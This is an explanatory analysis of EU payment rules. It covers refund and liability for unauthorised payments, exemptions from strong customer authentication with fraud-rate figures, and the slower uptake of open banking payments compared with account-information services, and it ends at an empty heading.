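2. Under Article 73 the bank must return the €800 by the end of Wednesday. It must date the credit no later than the day the money left, so she loses no interest.
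3. If the initiation company is liable, it must immediately repay the bank on request, including any losses the refund caused. Article 92 gives the bank a similar claim against any other payment company responsible for the loss, including one that failed to use strong customer authentication.
4. Under Article 72 the initiation company must prove that, within its part of the process, the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults.

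Who bears the loss often depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a thief tricks a customer into revealing her login details and uses them at an online checkout. If the company can show that it passed the order on correctly and that the bank accepted the codes, the bank bears the loss, apart from any share the customer must bear. Suppose instead that an intruder sends the order from the company's own servers, and the bank has waived its check for that payment. The company could hardly prove that its part worked, so it would have to repay the bank. A company that has lost its records is in the same position, because any doubt about its part counts against it.

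Article 90 covers payments that the customer approved but that went wrong, for example when her rent leaves the account and never reaches the landlord's bank. Again the bank refunds her and can claim from the initiation company, which must prove that the bank received the order and that its own part worked. Article 90 sets no next-day deadline for the refund. Whether she can recover any further loss, such as a late fee on the rent, depends on her contracts and the law that governs them.

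### What the customer may have to pay

Even after the refund, Article 74 determines how much of the €800 loss the customer finally bears, based on how the thief got in and how the customer behaved.

| What happened | Her share of the €800 |
|---|---|
| She could not have noticed the theft of her card or login before the payment | Nothing |
| An employee or contractor of the bank or another payment company caused the loss | Nothing |
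| She had already reported the theft | Nothing |
| The bank did not require strong customer authentication | Nothing, even if she was careless |
| She could have noticed the theft in time, but was not grossly negligent | Up to €50 |
| She failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to keep her login safe or report the theft | €800 |
| She took part in the fraud | €800 |

Member states may reduce her share unless she acted fraudulently or intentionally.

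A bank can recover up to €800 instead of €50 if it shows that the customer was grossly negligent, so it has a strong reason to allege this. The directive's main provisions do not define gross negligence. According to European Law Blog's *Payment Fraud and Consumer Protection in EU Law*, the preamble describes it as a significant degree of carelessness and leaves the assessment largely to national law. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and a record showing that someone used the correct login is not necessarily enough.

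Until recently it was unclear whether a bank could withhold a refund while it argued that the customer had been negligent. The question reached the EU's highest court through the case of a Polish customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. He also tricked her into giving him a code the bank had texted her, then transferred 3,000 zlotys (about €705) to himself. She reported it the next day, but the bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent.

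The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (15 October 2026) requires the bank to refund the customer first, and allows it to claim the money back afterwards if it can prove the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception to refunding first is when the bank suspects the customer of fraud. The judges noted that the directive contains no such exception for negligence, and that customers would otherwise have to sue for their own money.

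According to European Law Blog, the Polish court observed that banks generally refused the refund and left customers to sue, rather than suing customers for negligence themselves. Many people would probably give up over a sum like €705, so the rule on who must go to court can matter as much as the rule on who finally pays.

The PSR would largely reverse the judgment. Under the compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) published in April, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could hold back the refund if it told the customer why in writing. It would then have 15 business days to pay or justify its refusal. Before reaching a conclusion, it would have to ask her what happened, and it could not treat silence as proof against her.

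In both PSD2 and the PSR, the paragraph on payments sent through an initiation company repeats the next-day refund rule but not its exceptions. Under a literal reading, the bank would have to refund the customer in Vienna by Wednesday whatever it suspected, although a court might well apply the exceptions to these payments too.

### The banks' objection

The bank must refund the customer first, even when the loss may be due to a mistake by a company the bank did not choose. PSD2 does not let the bank make access depend on a contract, so it cannot require terms for settling disputes or charge for the risk. Scott McInnes, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, says in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026) that banks had to build infrastructure largely for potential competitors and could not charge them for access. Refunds add to that cost. Trying to recover an €800 refund from a company in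 another country may cost the bank more than it gets back, and the claim may be worth little if the company has failed.

The best argument for making the bank pay first is that someone has to, and the customer is the least able to do it. The customer cannot see whose system failed, whereas the bank holds the account and has its own record of how the order arrived. In many cases the thief also got past the bank's own check. A contract between the bank and the outside company would make it easier to settle claims, but a bank that could insist on a contract could also refuse to sign one, as Sofort feared in 2013. PSD2 therefore makes the outside company liable by law for the damage it causes, which is what the German banks had wanted from contracts.

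The bank may still not get its money, because its claim depends on the company's finances and the insurance or guarantee that PSD2 requires. In the Council of the European Union's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026), the agreed text of PSD3, lawmakers acknowledge that initiation and information companies have had difficulty obtaining insurance, and would let them hold extra capital instead. Some losses will stay with banks, but I think that is still the better place for them, because a bank can spread the cost over all its customers.

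### When the customer approves the payment herself

All of this applies only if the customer did not authorise the payment. Suppose a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department. If the customer reads out a code and the caller uses it to make a transfer, she has not authorised the payment. If he persuades her to enter and approve the transfer herself, to an account he describes as safe, she may well have authorised it. *Předala podvodníkovi i SMS kód. Banka přesto musí peníze nejprve vrátit*, an article on the Czech personal finance site Měšec.cz, points out that the October judgment does not help a customer who consented to the payment in this way. PSD2 gives her no right to a refund, even though she has lost the same €800.

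The PSR would keep this distinction but add a refund for one kind of deception. The Council of the European Union text sets these conditions:

- The customer is a consumer, and the fraudster pretended to be her own payment provider.
- He used a communication channel attributed to that provider, such as its telephone number.
- She notified the provider without undue delay after discovering the fraud, and reported it to the police.
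- She did not act fraudulently or with gross negligence, which the provider would have to disprove her good faith to show.

The provider would have 15 business days after receiving the customer's notice and the police report to refund the full amount or justify a refusal. The customer would not have to bear the first €50.

According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the refund for bank impersonation would not cover investment scams, romance scams or callers posing as police officers. In an earlier draft of the preamble, the Council of the European Union argued that refunding every fraudulent payment would be too expensive and could make customers less careful. It singled out bank impersonation because this fraud damages banks' reputation and people's trust in electronic payments. That is a reason to protect the banking system, but it does little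 to explain why victims of fake police officers deserve less.

Banks object even to this limited refund. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2512110023*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, says the rule "places risks on [payment service providers] that they cannot control". The complaint has some merit, because a bank cannot stop a stranger from faking its phone number. The PSR would require telecoms companies to act against such fakes, but according to The Paypers it would not expose them to compensation claims. Online hosting services that ignored reports of fraudulent content could have to compensate payment providers.

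### Direct debits

PSD2 gives the most protection to customers who pay by direct debit, where the payee chooses the amount and the customer does not approve each collection. Suppose a gym that normally collects €45 a month takes €450. Article 76 of the EU directive, which covers payments started by or through a payee, entitles the customer to a refund if her authorisation did not state the exact amount and the sum was higher than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and her contract. The bank can ask her to prove both conditions.

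For direct debits in euros, a customer has an unconditional right to a refund for eight weeks after the money leaves her account. Under Article 77, the bank must pay within ten business days of her request. She and the bank can agree to exclude this right, but only if she gave her consent directly to the bank and, where applicable, received details of the payment at least four weeks ahead. If she never agreed to any direct debit, the payment is unauthorised and the longer thirteen-month limit applies.

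The refund does not cancel a debt, so the gym can still demand the €450 if she owes it. A dishonest customer can also use the gym for a month and then take the money back, which costs honest businesses money. The refund right makes sense because the customer approved the payee without seeing each amount. With an ordinary payment through an initiation company, she sees the amount before approving it.

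### When an app leaks her transaction history

Now suppose that a thief broke into the servers of the customer's budgeting app and copied a year of her transactions, but no money left the account in Vienna. The refund rules do not apply, because PSD2 defines a payment transaction as placing, transferring or withdrawing funds. The bank owes her nothing, and there is no fixed sum or deadline for the app to pay her.

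A customer whose account data is stolen from an app's servers can claim compensation from the app under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, but she has to show that she suffered harm and that the breach caused it. The app's compulsory insurance may help it pay, but does not make her case easier to prove. Supervisors can investigate the company and act against it. The bank may not be able to shut the app out, because its power to do so covers unauthorised or fraudulent access to the account, and the thief took copies from the app's servers.

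The proposed Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would leave this gap open. The Council of the European Union's text treats both payments and account access as unauthorised if the customer did not consent to them, but it exempts account information companies from the articles on refunds and liability.

Lawmakers could set a fixed sum for leaked data, say €100 per customer. An app that leaked the data of all its 250,000 customers would then owe €25 million, while the minimum insurance for an app of that size was about €105,000 in the earlier example. The same €100 would go to a customer who is never harmed and to one whose violent former partner learns from her payments where she now lives. No single sum fits both customers, whereas the bank's records show the amount of a stolen payment.

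A leak can eventually cause financial loss, because thieves use the data to steal money. If a caller uses leaked details of a customer's purchases to pose as her bank and she approves an €800 transfer, she will probably bear the loss herself under PSD2. Under the PSR, her bank would have to refund her if she met the conditions, but it could not use the PSR's liability articles to recover the money from the app. It would have to rely on other law and prove that the caller got his information from that leak.

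## When Europe waives strong customer authentication, and for which payments

A European bank that skips strong customer authentication usually has to bear the loss if a thief made the payment. Even so, only about 40% of electronic card payments, by number, went through strong customer authentication in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). EU law permits most of the omissions, and its conditions depend on more than whether the customer is viewing account information or making a payment.

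### The default rule

Article 97 of PSD2 requires strong customer authentication when a customer opens her payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that could lead to fraud or other abuse, such as adding a name to her list of trusted payees. The rule also applies when she goes through an outside company, and the bank must let that company rely on the bank's own login procedure.

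By default, viewing an account requires the same two independent elements as making a payment from it. For remote payments, meaning those made over the internet or through another device for distance communication, the law also requires the proof to be tied to a specific amount and payee. The industry calls this dynamic linking.

Suppose a customer buys a lamp online for €90. Her bank's app shows her the amount and the name of the shop, and she approves with her fingerprint. Her phone uses a stored secret key to compute a code from those two details, and the bank accepts the code for that order only. If someone changes the amount to €900 or substitutes another account, the code no longer matches and the bank must refuse the payment. The transaction numbers that Sofort collected did not always have this protection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018),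 which contains the detailed rules, does not require a particular technology but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities. When the final price is unknown in advance, the code covers the maximum the customer has agreed to.

Dynamic linking protects a payment order once the payer approves it. If the payee was already false when the payer saw the order, the authentication code ties the approval to the false payee.

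The Commission limited the requirement to remote payments because they attract more fraud. In 2024, fraud accounted for 0.091% of the value of remote card payments and 0.007% of the value of card payments made in person. Remote payments made up about 28% of card spending but about 83% of card fraud.

Viewing an account has no equivalent of dynamic linking. The law does not require the code a customer uses to open her account to be specific to certain transactions or dates. For outside apps, the consent record specifies these instead.

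### The exemptions and their limits

PSD2 required the EBA to base exemptions on the level of risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, and the channel. The chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* in the 2018 regulation sets out nine cases based on those criteria. The table lists them, using the current period for viewing an account, which was originally 90 days.

| What the customer does | Limit | When the full check returns |
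|---|---|---|
| Views her balance and the last 90 days of transactions | No disclosure of sensitive payment data | On first access, and once more than 180 days have passed since the last check |
| Pays contactless in a shop | €50 per payment | After earlier payments totalling more than €150, or after more than five of them |
| Pays a fare or parking fee at an unattended machine | None | Never |
| Makes a small remote payment | €30 per payment | After earlier payments totalling more than €100, or after more than five of them |
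| Pays someone on her list of trusted payees | None | When she creates or changes the list |
| Repeats a payment of the same amount to the same payee | None | When she sets up, changes or first makes the series |
| Moves money between her own accounts at one bank | None | Never |
| Pays as a business through a dedicated corporate system | Supervisors must find the system equally secure | Never |
| Makes a remote payment that the provider rates as low-risk | €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | When the risk analysis raises a warning, or the fraud rate gets too high |

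A customer who links a budgeting app to her bank account on 1 January proves her identity that day, and the app can fetch her recent transactions without a new check until the end of June. Under the original rule, it would have lost access at the beginning of April unless she authenticated again. The exemption doesn't cover records older than 90 days, so an app that needs two years of records has to get them soon after she authenticates.

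The European Commission has since split the viewing rule into one article for customers who go directly to their bank and another for those who use an information company. Since July 2023 banks have had to grant the exemption for the second group. Previously they could decide, which let them make rival apps tiresome to use by demanding frequent checks. A bank may still insist on a check if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access.

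For contactless and small remote payments, the running totals limit what a thief can take, but by less than they first appear to, because they count only earlier payments and not the current one. Suppose a thief steals a card just after its owner has used her PIN and makes contactless payments of €50. His fourth payment goes through because the first three total exactly €150, which does not exceed the limit, so he gets €200. If the bank counts payments instead of euros, a literal reading of the rule lets him make six, for €300. With remote payments of €30, he gets €120 if the bank counts euros and €180 if it counts payments.

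The exemption for trusted payees has no cap on the payment amount. Once a customer has put her landlord on her list, her bank may let her send him €50 or €5,000 without a code. She proved her identity when she added him, and the money can only go to him. The weak point is adding a payee, because a swindler who persuades her to list his account needs to deceive her only once.

The exemption for recurring payments is narrower because the amount must be the same each time. If the rent rises from €850 to €880, the customer has to authenticate the change. Variable recurring payments, used in Britain, let the amount vary within limits that the bank checks. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank are exempt because the money stays hers. Payments at toll gates are exempt partly because a driver stopping to authenticate could cause a queue or an accident.

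### Payments judged low-risk

Only the last exemption has a limit that depends on the provider's fraud record. The individual payment and the provider must each pass a test.

The provider first analyses the payment in real time. It must find no abnormal spending pattern, no unusual information about the customer's device, no malware, no known fraud scenario, no abnormal location of the payer and no high-risk location of the payee. It combines the results with the customer's payment history into a risk score.

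The provider then needs a low enough fraud rate:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

The rate covers a rolling 90 days, and money the provider recovers still counts as fraud. The annex to the Commission's regulation sets the maximum rates for each amount:

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Maximum fraud rate for remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate for remote credit transfers |
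|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

Suppose a bank carried out €500 million of remote credit transfers in the past 90 days, of which €60,000 were fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.012%, which is above the 0.01% allowed for transfers of up to €250 but below the 0.015% allowed for transfers of up to €100. The bank may therefore exempt a transfer of €100 or less if the real-time analysis finds nothing wrong. A transfer of €101 needs strong customer authentication, and so does one of €80 from a phone that looks suspicious, unless another exemption applies.

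Suppose the same bank had a fraud rate of 0.009% last quarter, which let it exempt transfers of up to €250, and the rate has now risen above 0.01%. The bank must immediately report the increase to its supervisor and explain how it will bring the rate down, but it can keep using the €250 limit unless the rate stays above 0.01% for a second consecutive quarter. If it has to stop, it can resume after one quarter at or below 0.01%, once it has notified the supervisor and shown the figures. It must also have its method and fraud rates audited every year, with an external auditor in the first year and at least every third year after that.

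The rate is flawed because it covers payments that went through strong customer authentication as well as exempted ones. Suppose the bank wins a corporate client that sends €100 million of salaries through a secure system, with no fraud. Total fraud is still €60,000, but the rate falls to 0.01%. The bank may then exempt transfers of up to €250, although its other customers' payments are no safer.

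A fraud rate of 0.012% is high for credit transfers in Europe. The EBA and ECB put the average for remote transfers at 0.001%, low enough for the €500 limit. The average for remote card payments was 0.091%, which would qualify only for the €100 limit, although that average includes purchases from merchants outside Europe. The low-risk exemption is the most common one for remote card payments, but banks rarely use it for credit transfers, despite the low fraud rate. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be because banks put security ahead of convenience.

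### Who decides and who pays

Except when an information company is reading the account, providers can choose whether to apply an exemption, and customers have no right to one. When a customer pays through a payment initiation company, the bank authenticates her using its own procedure, so in practice the bank decides. She may therefore have to enter a code for a €20 purchase at one bank but not for an €80 purchase at another.

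A provider that skips the check is liable if the payment is fraudulent, so it has a reason to use the exemptions sensibly. At an overall fraud rate of 0.012%, the expected loss on a €95 transfer is about one cent. Even if exempted transfers were ten times as risky as the average, the expected loss would be about eleven cents, which a bank may well accept to save its customer from entering a code. It would be more reluctant to skip the check for a €95 transfer to an unknown account from a device it has never seen.

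Passing strong customer authentication can work against a customer whom a scammer has persuaded to make a payment. Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud. The EBA (2025) attributes this large share mainly to scams that trick people into starting payments. Another possible cause, according to the joint report with the ECB, is that banks in some countries may treat every payment that passed strong customer authentication as authorised. In Austria, payment companies bore about 40% of credit transfer losses, whereas in most countries customers bore more than 80%.

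### Payments the payee starts

Article 97 applies when the payer starts the payment. The payee starts direct debits, as well as card payments in which a merchant charges a stored card for a subscription or a variable bill. The customer is typically absent when that happens, so she can't provide a fingerprint.

For card payments, the customer must authenticate when she gives the merchant a mandate, the standing permission to charge her card. The merchant can then collect without a new check. The amount can vary, unlike under the exemption for recurring payments, and none of the exemptions' amount limits apply. For direct debits, the main protection is the eight-week right to a refund after the payment. Which of these routes is open to a purchase by an AI agent would depend on whether it counts as the customer's payment or the merchant's.

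Merchants benefit when payments fall outside the rule on strong customer authentication, and some payments have been wrongly treated as outside it. Of the remote card payments made without strong customer authentication in 2024, providers reported 22% as started by the merchant and 26% as outside the rule for other reasons. Some of the second group belong there, such as orders by post or telephone and payments to companies outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EBA and ECB still consider 26% too high and want to know whether providers are applying the rule correctly. A purchase on a shop's website is started by the customer, even though the order reaches her bank through the shop.

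### Fraud with and without the check

Reported payment fraud in the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the 2024 total and cards for €1.3 billion. The fraud rate was still much lower for credit transfers (0.001%) than for cards (0.033%), because far more money moves by credit transfer.

For card payments within the EEA, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong customer authentication as with it. Where the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong customer authentication than without it.

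Neither comparison measures how much fraud the check prevents, because the exemptions determine which payments are checked. This is clearest for credit transfers. Suppose a bank exempts €100 million of transfers by companies and between customers' own accounts, which have a fraud rate of 0.0001%. It checks another €100 million sent to payees its customers have never paid before, and the check cuts their fraud rate from 0.01% to 0.005%. The bank then records €100 of fraud on the exempt transfers and €5,000 on the checked ones, even though the check halved fraud in the second group.

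The card figures could understate how much authentication reduces fraud, because some exempted payments are ones the provider has already judged safe. They could also overstate it, since the payments made without authentication include merchants' charges to stored cards and payments to distant countries, where fraud is higher for other reasons. The EBA and ECB also think some criminals target payments likely to be exempt. A fairer test would compare otherwise similar remote payments of €29 and €31, although criminals who know the €30 limit would distort that comparison too.

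The joint report also gives fraud rates for remote card payments by the reason the provider skipped the check. These are for the second half of 2024:

| Reason for skipping the check | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.02% |
| Low risk | 0.08% |
| Small payment | 0.11% |
| Started by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Other, reported as outside the rule | 0.16% |

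The €30 cap limits the loss from each fraudulent payment but does little to make fraud rarer, since small payments have a fairly high fraud rate. Payments to trusted payees have a low fraud rate on cards, but one of the higher rates among exempted credit transfers. This is probably because a trusted payee on a card is normally a shop, which is of little use to a thief, while a trusted payee for transfers can be anyone's account, including one that a swindler persuaded the customer to add.

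Strong customer authentication does not protect a customer who is tricked into approving a payment. Cases in which the criminal manipulated the payer rose from 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024. In many of these cases, the customer approves the correct amount to the account shown on her screen, and dynamic linking works as intended. Strong customer authentication has made stolen logins less useful, and part of the increase may come from criminals switching to manipulation.

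### What the PSR would change

The agreed text of the PSR keeps strong customer authentication and extends it in several places. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) explains that dynamic linking would apply whenever a customer places a payment order remotely, and that the preamble counts contactless smartphone payments as remote unless an exemption applies. Paying by phone at a shop's terminal would then require a code tied to the amount and the payee, which payments in shops do not need today.

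Payment companies would also have to let customers authenticate with the EU's digital identity wallets, apps in which citizens can keep official proof of identity. They would have to offer free help to customers who find the check difficult, including elderly and disabled people and those without a smartphone. Technical suppliers and card schemes that failed to support the check would have to compensate for direct losses, up to the amount of the payment.

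Providers already have to watch for stolen login details, malware and known fraud patterns, even when they exempt a payment. The PSR would also require them to share information about fraud with one another, and would make them liable in some circumstances for losses caused by poor monitoring. That is a reasonable response to the growth in manipulation, since a bank can notice that a customer is suddenly sending her savings to a new account even when her fingerprint is genuine.

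Clifford Chance notes that the EBA must review and update the technical standards, which set amounts such as €30 and the permitted fraud rates. These numbers could therefore change without another vote in Parliament.

### What raises the amount of proof

Under these rules, a customer can need more proof to view an account than to pay from it. She must complete strong customer authentication the first time she checks her balance through a new app, but may not need it to send €5,000 to a landlord on her trusted list. A €35 purchase normally requires it if she has never used the shop, though her provider may waive this for a low-risk payment, and may also waive it if the shop is on her trusted list.

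A payment needs more proof mainly when the amount is larger, the customer has not approved the payee before, or the provider has more fraud. The bank can observe each of these without taking the outside company's word for it. Running totals can also increase the proof needed, because many small payments can together do as much harm as a large one. These rules are more finely graded than the licences, which either let a company initiate payments or don't.

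The exemptions from strong customer authentication are also much more finely graded for payments than for reading. For account data, they depend only on whether the customer has been through the check before, how long ago, and whether the records are more than 90 days old. There is no cumulative limit on an app that fetches a customer's transactions four times a day, and the rules treat a record of a payment to a cancer clinic the same as one to a supermarket. Two of the three criteria that PSD2 gave the EBA for exemptions, the amount or recurrence of the transaction and the channel used to carry it out, make sense only for payments.

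The time limit on read access has one advantage over the payment rules. An app the customer has forgotten loses access after 180 days unless she authenticates again, whereas a trusted payee stays on her list until she removes it.

Lawmakers could require a new check after an app has made a certain number of read requests, or before it sees the names of payees. The low-risk exemption would be harder to adapt to read access because it depends on a fraud rate that the provider can calculate every quarter, and a bank cannot count copied transaction histories the way it counts stolen payments.

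## Why payment initiation grew more slowly than account information in Europe

Under EU rules, a customer who has passed strong customer authentication can let a budgeting app read her account for 180 days, while most payments through an outside company require a new check by her bank. This difference should make account access spread faster than payment initiation, as it did in Britain for about five years after open banking launched there in 2018, before payments overtook it.

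### Which service is ahead

Britain has the best figures. In 2017 its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to open their accounts to outside companies, and those banks report their traffic to Open Banking Limited. Open Banking Limited's *Adoption analysis* for January 2024 shows that payment users overtook data users in August 2023. In January 2024, 8.2% of online banking customers made an open banking payment, and 7.2% had a data connection in use.

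Open banking payments rise in January, when people pay their self-assessment tax. About 5.4 million people and small firms made one that month, 0.7 million more than in December. Without the extra payers, the share of customers making payments would have been about 7.1%, level with the share using data connections. The lead for payments has grown since, and Open Banking Limited calls it decisive in its *Adoption analysis* for March 2025. Payments also got ahead partly because the use of data connections stopped growing. The share of customers with one fell from 6.9% in May 2022 to 6.4% in September 2023, and Money Dashboard, a well-used budgeting app, left the market the following month.

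Other measures give different answers:

| Measure in Britain | Account information | Payment initiation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using it, January 2024 | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Share of calls to banks, 2025 | About four in five | About one in five |
| Growth in calls, 2025 | 24% | 53% |
| Growth in user connections, 2025 | 35% | 36% |

Counting calls, which are requests from a company's software to a bank, greatly favours reading over payment. An app that fetches the balance and transactions of two accounts four times a day makes 480 calls a month for one user. *Open banking in 2025 now part of the UK's everyday financial life*, an analysis by Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited, gives about 4.8 billion calls for payments in 2025 and 351 million completed payments, or roughly 14 calls for each. At that rate, one user of the app generates as much traffic in a month as 34 payments,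 even if she never opens it.

User connections are a better measure, although Open Banking Limited counts a customer with accounts at two bank brands twice. Payment connections had been growing faster than account information connections, but in 2025 the two grew at almost the same rate. The number of payments rose by 57%, which suggests that the average payer used the service more often.

Growth has since slowed in places. In June 2026 Open Banking Limited counted 40.16 million payments, 2.81 billion API calls and 18.81 million user connections, but connections had fallen 4.2% in a month. API calls reached 2.92 billion in September, according to its *API Performance Stats*.

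Reading account data still has a much higher estimated economic value than initiating payments. In *Unlocking the everyday* (Open Banking Limited, 2026), the consultancy EY estimated the yearly benefit of open banking at £1.4 billion for accounting and £370 million for credit and debt management, both of which depend mostly on reading, and at £65 million for payments to businesses. EY had no adoption data for each use and had to estimate adoption, so the combined ratio of 27 to one is rough, but fairly large errors would still leave reading well ahead.

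There is much less evidence for the EU. Open Banking Limited's *Executive summary* of its 2024 impact report cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that around 2% of digital consumers in France, Spain, Italy and Germany used open banking in 2022. Open Banking Limited's *Impact Report 4 sees significant growth in open banking payments* (2023) puts the share of consumers in Britain at 11%. Both figures combine reading and paying, so they show that the four EU countries were well behind Britain, but not whether payment initiation lagged behind account information there.

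So the claim holds for Britain's early years, is now wrong there by number of customers, and remains plausible but unproven for the EU.

### What one connection is worth

A florist who links her bank account to an accounting package no longer has to type in her transactions every week. She needs only her bank and the software company to agree, so her suppliers and customers don't have to do anything.

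Small firms took up open banking earlier than consumers, which Open Banking Limited attributed mainly to accounting software. It counted about 750,000 small firms using open banking in March 2023, or 16% of all small firms. But small firms were slower to use it for payments. In January 2024, 25% of those active in open banking did so, compared with 56% of active consumers.

A lender also gains from a single connection. If reading an applicant's transactions lowers the chance of default on a £5,000 loan by one percentage point, the connection is worth about £50 to the lender. Suppose a shop pays 1% in card fees, or 80p on an £80 sale. GoCardless (2026), a company that collects bank payments for businesses, advertises savings of up to 48% compared with cards. At the full 48%, the shop would save 38p per sale, so it would need about 130 such sales to gain as much as the lender does from one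 applicant.

The lender is also in a stronger position than a merchant to ask customers to log in to their banks. Someone who wants a loan will usually put up with it, but a shopper who finds it annoying can pay by card.

Read access also has commercial problems. Scott McInnes, the lawyer Ifrim interviewed, says that basic aggregation, which displays several accounts in one place, has become a commodity. Budgeting apps may have many users and still earn little from them.

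### The bank's check at every payment

McInnes considers authentication at the moment of payment the biggest source of friction, especially in online shopping. The customer leaves the shop's page for her bank's, proves who she is, and then has to get back to the shop's page. The payment company cannot improve these steps, because the bank runs the check. If the bank's page is slow or confusing, the shop can lose the sale.

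If 5% of customers give up at each check, a budgeting app risks losing each user two or three times a year. A supermarket that takes a weekly order runs that risk 52 times a year.

British recurring payments give some support to this explanation. The customer passes the check when she sets up the permission, and later payments within its limits go through without her. Recurring payments grew by 98% in 2025, compared with 52% for single payments. But they started from a much smaller base, and they mostly move money between a customer's own accounts, where she has little to worry about.

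The check can't be the whole explanation, since payment initiation overtook account information in Britain while it was in force. The check matters most where payment initiation competes with cards, because most card payments go through without it.

The PSR would make read access easier still. After the first access, the information company would carry out the 180-day check itself, so its customers would no longer be interrupted by the bank's login page. The bank would still authenticate customers for payments, but it could do so with two physical traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, which McInnes thinks could reduce friction considerably.

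### Refunds, rewards and the payments that moved first

If a customer pays £80 by card for shoes that never arrive, she can usually ask her card company to reverse the charge. For many credit card purchases above £100, British law also makes the lender jointly liable with the shop. PSD2 gives customers no such claim when they pay through a payment initiation company.

Her card may also give her cashback. At 0.5%, she would get 40p on an £80 purchase, more than the 38p the shop saves in the earlier example. Even if the shop passed its entire saving on to her, she would be 2p worse off and would lose the card's protection.

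People first used open banking payments where refunds and rewards matter little, as we would expect if the lack of them holds payments back elsewhere. In 2023, Open Banking Limited gave tax payments, transfers into digital wallets and credit card repayments as typical examples. The customer trusts the payee, there are no goods to send back, and cards seldom offer rewards for such payments. In January 2025, the British tax authority collected 1.3 million open banking payments worth £4.7 billion, about £3,500 each. These were just over 5% of all open banking payments that month, so tax alone doesn't explain the growth. In March 2025, the average open banking payment was still £473, far more than a typical shop purchase.

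Payment initiation is now growing in ordinary shopping. TrueLayer, a payment initiation company that claims 40% of British open banking payments, reported 500% growth in online shopping and named Ryanair and Just Eat among its new merchants. That figure is the company's own and probably starts from a low base. Open Banking Limited records that Amazon added the option in Britain in 2026. Large merchants such as Amazon have refund policies that many shoppers already trust, which makes card protection less important. The missing refund right probably matters most at small shops that the customer has never heard of.

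### Merchants have to agree too

A payment needs a payee that accepts it. If one shopper in ten is willing to pay from her bank account and one shop in ten offers the option, about 1% of purchases can be made this way. A budgeting app doesn't depend on shops, so every customer who wants one can have one. Card networks solved the problem of getting shops to accept their cards decades ago, and nearly every online shop now takes them.

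A merchant that accepts open banking payments must add them to its checkout and explain them to customers, and it will still need to accept cards. It saves on card fees only when customers switch. The saving also depends on the size of the sale, because some open banking companies charge a fixed fee. If that fee is 20p and a card costs 1%, the payee saves £34.80 on a £3,500 bill but pays 10p more on a £10 lunch. EY's estimates fit this pattern, valuing the benefit of open banking payments in physical shops at £2 million a year, out of a possible £1.9 billion.

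GoCardless has signed up 37,323 businesses for open banking payments since 2021, more than one in three of its customers. Its system switches the payer to direct debit when open banking is unavailable, so a merchant who wants to be sure of payment still keeps an older method as a backup. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* lists uncertain pricing and fragmented standards as barriers for payment companies.

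British banks and payment companies have started to deal with this together. The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch Open Banking payment scheme* (2026) describes a scheme they launched in June 2026, with one rulebook, a commercial model and a process for disputes. At first it covers recurring payments but not one-off purchases.

### What banks gain and lose

PSD2 bars banks from charging for either read or payment access, but payment access costs them more. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays her bank a fee, which EU law caps at 0.2% for consumer cards. At that rate, her bank earns up to 16p on an £80 purchase. If she pays through an initiation company, her bank earns no fee and must still refund her if the payment was unauthorised, before any claim against the initiation company. A budgeting app might eventually help a competitor win her savings, but the bank doesn't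 lose a fee each time she uses it.

McInnes argues that the ban encouraged banks to do the minimum needed to comply. Some interfaces were unreliable or gave incomplete data, and their design varied between banks and countries. National regulators found the prohibition on obstacles hard to enforce, so they acted slowly and sometimes not at all. The rules also added complexity. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023), part of its review of PSD2, note that a bank without an exemption must maintain both a main interface and a fallback. The Commission wanted to drop the fallback requirement where the main interface works properly.

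Bad interfaces hurt both services, but a failure does more damage at a checkout. Even in Britain, where the system is fairly reliable, about 14 million calls, or 0.48%, failed in September 2026. A budgeting app can repeat a failed request an hour later without the customer noticing. A shopper whose bank payment fails will probably pay by card instead, and may not try paying by bank again.

### Instant payments

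An ordinary transfer in euros usually arrives on the next business day. Banks could offer instant transfers from 2017, but many charged extra or didn't offer them. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 required banks in the euro area to receive them from January 2025 and send them from October 2025, within ten seconds and at no higher price than an ordinary transfer.

Before then, a shop had to rely on a confirmation like Sofort's. That was risky for a company that sold game credit or loaded a digital wallet, because the buyer could spend the balance before the money arrived.

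Britain did not have this problem, because its Faster Payments system has moved money within seconds since 2008, before open banking began. Open banking payments run over that system and made up 4.3% of its single immediate payments in January 2024 and 7.0% in March 2025. Fast transfers probably explain some of Britain's lead over the EU, but slow transfers cannot explain why read access was ahead of payment access in Britain until 2023.

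It is too early to tell how much the obligation will raise payment initiation in the euro area. The obligation could also make the missing protections more noticeable, because money sent to a dishonest shop is gone within seconds.

### The Netherlands and Germany

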